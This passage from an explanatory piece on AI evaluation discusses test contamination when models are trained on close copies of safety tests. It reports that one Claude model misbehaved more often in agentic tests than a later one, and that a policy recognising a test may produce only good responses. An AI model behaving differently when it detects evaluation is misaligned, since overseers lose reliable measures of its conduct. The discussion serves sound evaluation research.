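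The objection is therefore strong against training on close copies of the tests but weaker against broader training. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic didn't train on those scenarios. Training on the dataset of ethical advice improved results on agentic tests that it didn't resemble, so those tests remained useful. Developers can broaden training this way and reserve some settings only for testing, though they'll need new settings as people publish or reuse the old ones.

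Once a reward model has been trained on its test cases, they no longer measure how well it handles new cases. A test can also miss failures if the policy recognises it, because the policy may then write only good responses, and the reward model never has to score the bad ones the policy might produce in use. Developers can avoid depending on the policy by having people or another model write bad responses, then checking whether the reward model ranks them below good ones.
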